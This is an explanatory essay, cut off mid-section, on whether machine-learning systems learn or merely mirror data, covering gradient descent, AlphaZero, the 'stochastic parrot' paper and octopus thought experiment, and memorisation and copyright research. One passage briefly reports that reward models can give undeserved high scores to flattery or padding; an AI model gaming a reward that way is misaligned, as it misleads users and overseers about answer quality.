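# Do machine-learning systems learn, or only mirror their training data? The stochastic parrot description and the case of AlphaZero

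## How language models and game-playing systems are trained

Machine-learning systems are computer programs that get their behaviour from data or practice rather than from rules written by a programmer. People disagree about whether this process is learning. One side holds that such systems, above all the language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, only give back what people put in. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", said in an interview with Tech Brew (2021) that a computer producing well-formed English has "just reproduced the patterns" in its training text. The other side points to AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero started from random moves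 and trained by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. Within 24 hours it played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level.

### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

Both kinds of system use a neural network, a very large formula that turns one list of numbers into another. The network is made of small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer. The weights and some added constants, called biases, are the network's parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is a language model with 405 billion parameters, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Nobody chooses the parameters by hand. They start out random, so an untrained network's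 output is meaningless.

Training needs a target, which is the output the network should have produced, and a loss, which is a single number measuring how far the actual output was from the target. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. A parameter θ becomes θ − η·∂L/∂θ, where L is the loss, ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass through the layers, which makes the procedure practical even with billions of parameters.

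The arithmetic of training is the same whether the target comes from a book, a chess master or the result of a game. Much of the dispute over whether these systems learn or only mirror their data depends on which of these sources is used.

### One prediction, step by step

A language model takes text as input and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi", the network has received "The capital of Kenya is", and only three tokens can come next. The probabilities in this example are invented.

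| Possible next token | Probability before the update | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Mombasa | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| a | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Nairobi" and the network gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. A probability of 1 would make the loss zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The probabilities given to the wrong tokens affect the loss only because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

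Just before the network produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each token. The loss changes with each score at a rate equal to the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. To reduce the loss, a step of size 1 therefore raises the score of "Nairobi" by 0.75 and lowers the score of "Mombasa" by 0.60 and that of "a" by 0.15. Turning the new scores back into probabilities gives the right-hand column, and the loss drops to about 0.62. A real update changes the weights, which affect the scores only indirectly, and uses far smaller steps.

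The update slightly changes a great many weights, without storing a copy of the sentence. The network uses the same weights for every other prediction, so the probabilities after "The capital of Uganda is" also change, which may make that prediction better or worse. Billions of such changes might add up to a stored copy of the text, a general rule, or a mixture of the two, and the training procedure alone does not determine which.

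Pretraining repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a parlour game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, devised around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and is told the right answer after each wrong guess. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answers are already in it. Some of those answers depend on more than grammar, and a model picks up arithmetic, facts and prejudices in the same way. The textbook's examples include the word that completes "The square root of 4 is" and the name of the woman who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Another is "The professor said that", after which a model that has met "he" often enough may come to link professors with men.

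During pretraining, the network always continues from the true text, so its predictions don't affect the next input. During generation, a program draws a token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The network's parameters stay fixed during generation, but a chatbot can still follow a pattern after a user shows it a few worked examples. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning because performance improves without any change to the parameters.

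### Training data and test data

A low loss on the training text proves little, because a network could reach it by storing the text. Researchers therefore hold back part of the data and measure the loss there too. If it keeps falling on the training set and stops falling on the held-out set, the network is picking up peculiarities of its examples that do not help elsewhere. A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning recommends watching both numbers while a model trains. (Held-out data for checks during training usually goes by the name of validation set; the test set proper waits until the end.)

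Loss on unseen text falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam, 2024) points out that this trend is a much better guide to how well a model will predict text than to how well it will do on tests of reasoning. Data from the whole web also create a practical problem that researchers call contamination, in which a page in the test set has a near-copy in the training set.

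AlphaZero was tested against programs it had not played in training, since it had no body of text to divide into training and test sets. It lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Pretraining is a form of imitation because its target is whatever a person wrote. A chess network could be trained the same way, with positions from human games as input and the players' moves as targets. Correctly predicting a blunder would reduce the loss as much as correctly predicting a brilliant move, and a network with a perfect loss would predict human play perfectly, including the mistakes.

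But the training target specifies only the output, not how the network produces it. In "Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that gradient descent strengthens whatever internal patterns work well, wherever they came from. They conclude that training on human text is not a fundamental limit, but add that nobody knows how far language models will get.

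In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a score, and gradient descent makes the actions that scored well more likely. Nobody supplies the right output. For AlphaZero, the score was the result of the game under the rules: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. For a language model, the task might be a school problem like one in Jurafsky and Martin, which asks how many slices a man eats if he buys two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 each, and finishes them all. Suppose the model writes four solutions, and a checking program finds that only one ends in the correct number, 48. The update raises the probability of the tokens in that solution and lowers the probability of those in the other three. No person wrote the solution that the model is now more likely to produce. However, the program checks only the final number, so muddled working that happens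 to end in 48 scores as well as sound working.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a system already does some of the time. Random legal moves in chess still win some games, so AlphaZero had scores to learn from at the start. Random tokens will practically never solve the pizza problem, so developers begin with a pretrained model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, a family of language models whose earlier training was rich in worked reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama, whose earlier training was not. The guide attributes the difference to whether the model already corrected itself now and then. Language models therefore differ from AlphaZero in a way that favours the first side of the dispute, because human text supplies the behaviours from which reinforcement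 learning selects.

Models trained by imitation do not always imitate humans. In distillation, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way to make training cheaper, one model imitates the outputs of a stronger model. Reinforcement learning, in turn, can involve human input, because the score can come from people's opinions.

### What language models in use in 2026 have gone through

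The chatbots that most people use in 2026 have had both kinds of training. Jurafsky and Martin listed three stages of training in their January 2026 draft, and by August they had added a fourth, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The stages after pretraining are called post-training.

| Stage | What the update makes more likely | Where the target or score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The actual next token | Text, mostly from the web |
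| Instruction tuning | A given response to an instruction | A collection of example responses |
| Preference alignment | The preferred one of two responses | Judgements by people or by another model |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | A response that passes a check | A program |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that preference alignment commonly uses a second model, called a reward model, which is trained on people's choices to score answers, and that flattery or padding can earn undeserved high scores. The developers of Mellum 2, a language model from 2026, avoided this problem by choosing only tasks with an unambiguous automatic check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says they did not want a reward model whose errors could overwhelm the training signal.

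Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements in AI have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, which is a definition of pretraining. The journalist Kelsey Piper showed what pretraining alone produces in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026). She asked GPT-2, a small model from 2019 without post-training, who was president in 1880. It gave no answer and continued her sentence with invented political history. The result reflects both the lack of post-training and the fact that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, as Piper grants. A good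 pretrained model will often answer if the prompt looks like a list of questions and answers, because an answer is then the likely continuation.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from "its training was to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens". They argue that this inference leaves out the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. A reader of Piper's article objected in The Argument's comments that models at every stage are still next-token predictors, that post-training merely shifts the probabilities, and that nearly all the information is already in the pretrained model.

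The reader is right that the network still returns a probability for each possible next token after every stage, but reinforcement learning changes what those probabilities mean. After pretraining, 0.25 for "Nairobi" estimates how often that word would follow in text like the training text. After reinforcement learning, the number also depends on which responses passed a check, and it no longer estimates a frequency in anything people wrote. The point about information is stronger, and the failed experiment with Llama lends it some support. So pretraining remains the source of most of what a language model contains, but an account that stops there leaves out a stage in which the target was a correct result rather than a human sentence.

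### Five questions inside the word "learn"

People who argue about whether a machine learns are often answering different questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

- Does the system copy? Researchers can check this by comparing outputs with training data. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models store some passages word for word and also produce text that appears nowhere in their data. AlphaZero had no human games to copy.
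- Does it handle new cases? A sentence can be new while the problem it solves is a familiar one. Critics of language models stress that a small change in the wording or structure of a task can make performance collapse.
- Does it acquire knowledge? A pocket calculator handles sums that its maker never tried, but the maker put the rule in. The question here is whether training produced something usable that was absent before. Correct answers are only partial evidence, because a system can be right for the wrong reasons.
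- Does it find anything new? Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero came upon the twelve most popular human chess openings without having seen them. They were new to the program and old to chess players, so a claim of discovery has to specify for whom the thing was new.
- Does it understand? Bender and colleagues put most of their weight here, arguing that text without access to meaning cannot teach meaning. Test scores do not settle this by themselves, since two people can accept every result and still disagree about what understanding requires.

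## What calling a language model a stochastic parrot claims

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a March 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the dangers of building ever larger language models. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. According to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Gebru lost her job as head of Google's AI ethics team because of the paper.

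### The 2021 paper

Most of the paper is about harms that grow as language models get larger. Bender and colleagues listed a model from 2019 with 340 million parameters and one from 2021 with 1.57 trillion, and asked who would be harmed by such growth. They cited an estimate that training one model, with an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. They argued that text from the web overrepresents young people and rich countries, that models pick up its prejudices and can amplify them, and that the collections of text are too large for anyone to document properly. They also worried that researchers were raising scores on language tests without getting closer to machines that understand language.

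"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the parrot description in a section on why people trust machine-written text. Readers habitually form a picture of the writer's beliefs and intentions, even when a machine produced the text. One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. Fluent output can hide such an error. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

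That sentence contains two claims, that the model produces text by stitching and that the text lacks meaning. Bender and colleagues explained the second claim a few lines earlier. They wrote that the text has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Their reason was that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine can't do so.

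Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through this passage line by line. He grants the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with a listener, but answers that the data preserve the surface of those exchanges and leave out the intent behind them. He has more trouble with the claim that generated text reflects no model of the reader, because companies tune their models' text to an imagined reader, for instance by training on human ratings of answers.

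A footnote in the 2021 paper suggests recognising communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. The answer depends largely on law and company policy, and an engineer could not find it by examining the network.

### Form, meaning and the argument between them

The paper took its claim about meaning from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), in which Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

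1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth.
2. Training on next-token prediction supplies form and nothing else.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn the relation.
4. Therefore a system with only this training does not learn meaning.

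Bender and Koller put the first premise in mathematical terms. They defined meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression in a language and i is a communicative intent that e can convey. To understand e is to recover i. In their example, "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", a listener has to work out that the speaker means a pose with one hand inside the coat. The words also have a standing meaning, which stays the same from one use to the next. The listener combines this with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker to work out the intent. Bender and Koller claimed that neither the standing meaning nor the intent can be learned from form.

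The second premise is true of pretraining but not of all the training that developers now do afterwards. Bender and Koller imagined a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asked to run a program and give the output. They thought the request absurd because the form of a program does not include its inputs and outputs. Colleagues pointed out that some of the code consists of unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have "partial grounding", meaning a partial link from form to what it is about. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards goes further, because a program runs the model's code and the result changes the model's parameters. So their argument, on its own terms, does not cover what a model may learn about programming in that stage.

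The argument depends most on its third premise, which is more convincing for some subjects than for others. Someone who has read about coconuts but never seen or held one is plainly missing something. But Bender and Koller allowed that intents can also be about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems. Numbers are abstract too, and the relations among them may be all there is to know in arithmetic. Ordinary text is full of these relations, so a critic can accept the premise for physical objects but reject it for arithmetic.

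### The octopus

Bender and Koller supported the third premise with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

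The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has, the octopus fails because it has no way to connect the words to the things on the island.

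The octopus still learns which words can stand in for each other, and Bender and Koller thought that it could produce new sentences of the kind B used to write. They wrote that real models also pick up aspects of grammar and "some reflection of meaning". The thought experiment is therefore an argument against the claim that language models understand language, and it does not support the idea that they learn nothing or only repeat what they have read.

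A language model is trained on far more text than two islanders' gossip, including a large part of the web and its pages about bears. Bender and Koller argued that this makes no difference, because people keep having new things to convey, and an octopus without understanding would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

This overlooks the possibility of a rule that is neither a memorised list nor, in Bender and Koller's sense, understanding. The column addition taught at school fits on an index card and can add any of the trillion ordered pairs of whole numbers below a million. An octopus that worked out this method from examples on the cable would not need to store the sums. Bender and Koller could still say that it shuffles numerals without knowing what they count, but the two sides would then agree about what the octopus can do and disagree only about whether to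 call it understanding.

### What Bender and Koller expected language models to fail at

In their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", and they tried two of their examples on GPT-2. When the prompt was a request for help against a bear, the output included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. In five attempts at continuing "Three plus five equals", GPT-2 never produced eight, and four of the attempts gave seven, six, ten and five. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

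The prediction about sums had already failed by the time the paper appeared in July 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI had described that May, had no post-training, so it counts as a pure language model in their sense. Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that its largest version, shown some worked examples in the prompt, solved all of their two-digit additions and about 80% of their three-digit ones. They searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. Memorizing those sums cannot explain the score, although an 80% success rate suggests that GPT-3 had not fully mastered the method.

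Chatbots in 2026 routinely do such sums and give sensible advice about bears. Neither fact is direct evidence about the 2020 claim, because these systems have had post-training and many can call a calculator. The advice about bears would be weak evidence anyway, because the web contains plenty of it, while the octopus had none to draw on.

Bender and Koller considered a possible counterexample: translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, without any translated pairs. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. A test can't settle whether a machine understands if people reinterpret the result once a machine passes, and critics of the parrot description often make this complaint. The defence is that people can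 be wrong about what a test requires. As evidence, Bender and Koller cited a study in which BERT, an early Google model, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, then fell to the level of guessing once the researchers added examples that stopped certain words from giving away the answer.

### What the authors say in 2026

Bender presents the phrase as a description, which explains why she doesn't treat each new benchmark result as a reason to withdraw it. She told the Philadelphia radio station WHYY, in *Artificial voices sound like us*, that it was "a way to make vivid" the point that these systems do not understand. The description could still be wrong, and parts of it can be tested.

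The description was also only ever about language models, not artificial intelligence as a whole. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, so on her view "AI is a stochastic parrot" has no clear subject. Mitchell (2026) rejects that sentence in her title, *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*. She describes the paper's target as a mistake in reasoning, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that the models producing it are intelligent. She is right that this conclusion does not follow, but fluency does not show that a model lacks intelligence either, so someone who wants to show that a model lacks some ability needs a further argument, such as the one about form.

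The distinction between a model and the system around it matters more now than it did in 2021. A chatbot can look up a train timetable before it answers. Salvaggio accepts that this makes the chatbot more useful, but thinks it makes little difference to the question of meaning, because the timetable reaches the model as more text. But for agents, systems that let models call tools and pass work to each other, he writes in Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* that he is "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" and prefers to call them "stochastic flocks".

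Bender has not softened her view of language models. She told El País in February 2026 that they only manipulate form, and that readers supply the meaning by reflex. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) extend the argument to the words people use about AI. They object to terms such as "reasoning" and "hallucinating", and maintain that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. On this view, test scores are not evidence of whether a system is intelligent.

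Some of Emily Bender's remarks go further than the 2021 paper. At a lecture in November 2024, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, the remark is false. A Magic 8 Ball has a fixed set of replies, and the question doesn't affect which one comes up, whereas a language model's probabilities depend heavily on the question, which is why a good model can name the capitals of most countries. A weaker reading is that the same process produces true and false answers, and that nothing in next-token prediction rewards truth as such. This reading is fair for pretraining, but less fair for training in which a program checks whether the answer is right.

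### Parrots and mirrors

The phrase has taken on a simpler meaning in popular use. El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) explains it as having learned to repeat whatever is most likely in a conversation without understanding any of it. The interview in El País describes the models as repeating their training data probabilistically. This meaning leads easily to mirroring, the claim that a system's output contains nothing beyond the data people gave it.

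A system can fit the 2021 description without only mirroring its training data, and vice versa. It might find something new without understanding it, or understand a subject well and have nothing new to say about it. Bender and colleagues warned that models amplify the biases in their data, so they expected the output to differ from the input. But in a 2023 profile in TIME, Bender came close to saying that machine-learning systems only mirror their data. She said that it would take magic for such a system to learn anything its training data lack. That remark covers all of machine learning, including AlphaZero, whose training data came from its own games.

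In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor uses the mirror comparison for another purpose. She argues that AI systems reflect the patterns in records of past human behaviour, often enlarged or distorted, and worries that people will take this reflection of the past as a guide to what they should do or become. She could be right about that even if some outputs were entirely new.

One way to defend the view that language models only mirror their training data is to call every new output a remix of old material. Whether this claim is informative depends on the size of the pieces. A search of the training data can show that it is false if the pieces are whole sentences. But if they are single tokens, the claim is true of any text written with those tokens, including a proof that no mathematician has found, so it doesn't show that the output contains nothing new.

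"It's just a stochastic parrot" can therefore express several different claims, and evidence affects them differently.

| Version of the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model copies passages from its training text | Output that a search of the training text does not find |
| The model looks up which words most often follow a stretch of text | Sensible continuations of long passages that the training text does not contain |
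| The output contains nothing beyond the training data | A correct result that the data do not contain |
| No model of the world lies behind the text | Activity inside the network that tracks the situation described and affects the output |
| A system trained only on form cannot do a certain task | A system with only that training that does it |
| The system has no communicative intent | No test score alone, since people disagree about what intent requires |

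The evidence already described counts against the first and fifth of these claims, at least for simple sums. People go wrong when they refute one claim and say they have refuted another. For example, if a model writes a new poem, that shows it isn't only copying, but not whether it has intentions. Similarly, doubting that a model has intentions is not by itself a reason to expect wrong answers from it.

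### Whether good prediction requires a model of the world

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the parrot description with the example of a medical report. A doctor gives a patient a drug, watches what happens and writes it down. The doctor only has to observe the outcome, but a language model that trains on the report has the harder task of predicting it before reaching the words that describe it. They argue that to predict such outcomes really well, a model would need to capture something about how the drug acts on the body.

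Training favors models that use information relevant to their predictions, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the patients in a set of reports have a heart condition, and a drug helps 90% of patients without the condition recover but only 10% of those with it. A model that ignores the condition can do no better than give "recovered" a probability of 0.5 every time, and its average loss on that word is 0.69. A model that takes the condition into account can use 0.9 for patients without it and 0.1 for patients with it, which reduces the average loss to 0.33.

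But the model could achieve that reduction without learning any physiology, just by associating the name of the condition with the word "recovered". A model that had learned the physiology would do better only in cases the reports do not cover, such as a new drug that acts on the heart in the same way. The example with BERT and the telltale words shows that networks do take such shortcuts.

So the argument is strongest against the idea that imitating text limits what a model can learn. Text records events that its writers did not control, and a perfect predictor of text would have to know a great deal about those events. Real models are far from perfect predictors, and finding out how much of the world they represent requires experiments on the networks themselves, which a later section describes. Even a perfect predictor might not have communicative intent, so a defender of the 2021 paper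 can drop the claim that language models lack a model of the world and still maintain that they lack communicative intent.

### Why a language model is not a frequency table

The words "stitching together sequences" fit an older kind of language model, the n-gram model, very well. An n-gram model is a table of word sequences and how often each occurs in the training text. To continue "the capital of Kenya is", the program looks up how often that phrase appears and how often each word follows it. If the phrase appears 200 times and "Nairobi" comes next in 150 of them, the probability of "Nairobi" is 0.75. Bender and colleagues note that such models usually look back five words or fewer, and they cite one with 1.8 trillion entries.

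In the unfinished sentence "The capital of Kenya, as my aunt never tires of telling visitors, is", the last five words are "tires of telling visitors, is", which don't include "Kenya". If the table has no entry for those five words, the program falls back on a shorter sequence, such as "is", and predicts something like "a" or "the". A modern language model uses the whole sentence and easily predicts "Nairobi".

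A bigger table would not solve the problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible ten-token contexts is

50,000¹⁰ = 5¹⁰ × 10⁴⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁴⁶.

A training text of 15 trillion tokens, the size used for Llama 3.1, contains at most 1.5 × 10¹³ ten-token contexts. Comparing that with the number of possible contexts makes the objection look stronger than it is, because nearly all possible contexts are gibberish that no user will ever type. If only 20 tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be about 10¹³ sensible ten-token contexts, roughly as many as the training text could hold. There would be about 10²⁶ sensible twenty-token contexts, and the training text could include at most one in seven trillion of them. Users' prompts often run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so practically every long prompt is new to the model.

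Although Bender and colleagues knew that newer models use much longer contexts, they attributed the difference between these models and n-gram models to the size of the training data and the range of uses. Both kinds of model are trained on the same task, but systems with the same task can work in very different ways. An n-gram table keeps separate entries for "Kenya" and "Uganda", whereas a neural network has shared weights, so training on one passage can improve its predictions on another.

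The count rules out lookup, but a network might still rely on many loose templates, such as "the capital of [country] is [city]", rather than a model of the world. Filling in templates works for new sentences but fails when a problem doesn't fit any of them. Someone who calls language models parrots today could reasonably mean that they work this way. That is a claim about how far the models generalise, and anyone making it would have to accept that the models have learned the templates.

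### Models trained on images

Many chatbots now accept photographs as well as text, and developers train the underlying models on images paired with words. Bender and Koller anticipated the objection this seems to raise to the parrot description. They imagined a model that is trained on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They thought it would have no way to answer, because nothing in its training links the word "dog" to any part of a picture. Captions provide such a link, and Bender and Koller wrote that if developers add data of this kind, a system can conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represent communicative intent.

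How much captions help a model is less clear. Bender and Koller stressed that children learn language by interacting with people who attend to the same things. They cited an observation that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. They also cited an experiment in which infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a person speaking Mandarin, but not from television or radio. A collection of captioned photographs is more like television than conversation.

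A model that correctly counts the jumping dogs in a photograph it has never seen has done what Bender and Koller gave as an example of connecting language to the world. They also agreed that a learner can acquire more facets of meaning as it gets more kinds of information. On that view, a system can have meaning to a greater or lesser degree, but the 2021 definition rules out "any reference to meaning". For a model trained on captioned images, that claim no longer follows from the argument behind it.

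## Memorising and generalising

A model memorises when it stores particular training examples and does well on them because it saw them. It generalises when it does well on cases outside its training data. People who dismiss language models as parrots often mean that the models only memorise. Researchers check this by extracting training text from a finished model, by retraining a model without a chosen example, or by counting the bits of information a model has stored. They have found that the same network can do both, in proportions that depend heavily on the material.

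### Extracting text word for word

In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first half, produced the second half exactly while always choosing the most probable next token. A chatbot normally draws its tokens at random, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, asked how probable the exact continuation is. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

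p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of one correct token, given everything before it. Even a model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% will produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries on average.

Cooper and colleagues repeated the calculation from a new starting point every ten characters in 200 books, using 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. The researchers drew half of the 200 at random and picked the rest, which included famous titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. For two of these books, the table gives the share of the text that lies in passages a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

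| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | Probability of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
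| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. When Cooper and colleagues gave it just the first few words of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the entire book. A low average across a collection therefore doesn't show that a model has memorised little of any particular book.

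A very good predictor could conceivably produce 50 correct tokens without having stored them. To test this, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one novel, the most likely passage had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion. They also tested Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced only widely copied passages from a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

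Those exceptions may explain why *Harry Potter* is so easy to extract. Text that appears on thousands of web pages can change the parameters thousands of times. Cooper and colleagues expected popular books to be more heavily memorised for this reason, but they also write that nobody fully understands why models memorise some passages and not others.

Extraction is an imperfect definition of memorisation, because a model may be able to work out a text it has not stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that returns those digits may have stored them or calculated them. This objection is much weaker for a page of a novel, because no general rule determines what the novelist wrote next.

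Courts have had to decide whether a model contains its training data, and in November 2025 an English and a German court gave opposite answers within a week. In London, the High Court rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy of its photographs. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Justice Joanna Smith's finding that after training "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty accepted that the parameters do not reproduce any specific work but argued that this did not matter in law. In Munich, the Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that simple requests made ChatGPT reproduce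 large parts of the lyrics almost identically, and that the court treated lyrics fixed in a model's parameters as copies. OpenAI has appealed. It argues, in Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026), that models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can simply call up. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes a 2026 ruling against the music generator Suno, in which the Munich court reached the same conclusion and compared a model to a JPEG or MP3 file. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The London and Munich courts had different facts before them, since Getty had conceded that Stable Diffusion stored no copies, while GEMA could show lyrics that ChatGPT had produced. The results for *Harry Potter*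 and *Sandman Slim* suggest that whether a model stores a work depends on the work and the model.

### The effect of leaving an example out

A network might give the right answer for a training example even if that example had never been in the data. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) builds this comparison into the definition of memorisation. Feldman considered systems that assign labels, such as a network that names the bird in a photograph. The memorisation score of a training example is

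P(right label after training with the example) − P(right label after training without it).

The score uses probabilities because training involves chance, such as random starting parameters. Suppose researchers train 100 networks with a particular photograph of a bird and 100 without it. If 95 of the first group and 93 of the second name the bird correctly, the score is 0.02, and the other photographs were enough for the networks to learn to identify it. If only 15 of the second group do, the score is 0.80, and the networks trained with the photograph name the bird correctly mainly because they saw that photograph.

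*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, describes counterfactual memorisation, an extension to unlabelled text. This measure compares how well models predict a passage when it was in their training data and when it was not. The answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" would score low in a model that can do the arithmetic and high in one that cannot, although both produce the same digits.

The drawback is that every score needs repeated training runs. It is impractical to retrain a model with 405 billion parameters many times to learn about one web page. Extraction needs only the finished model, so most research on large models uses it.

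### Storage capacity in bits

Morris and colleagues measured memorisation by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to encode it. A token to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so "Nairobi" takes 2 bits at a probability of 0.25 and 0.89 bits at 0.54. They compared how many bits a passage takes under the model they wanted to examine and under a reference model, which represents what anyone could predict from general knowledge of such text.

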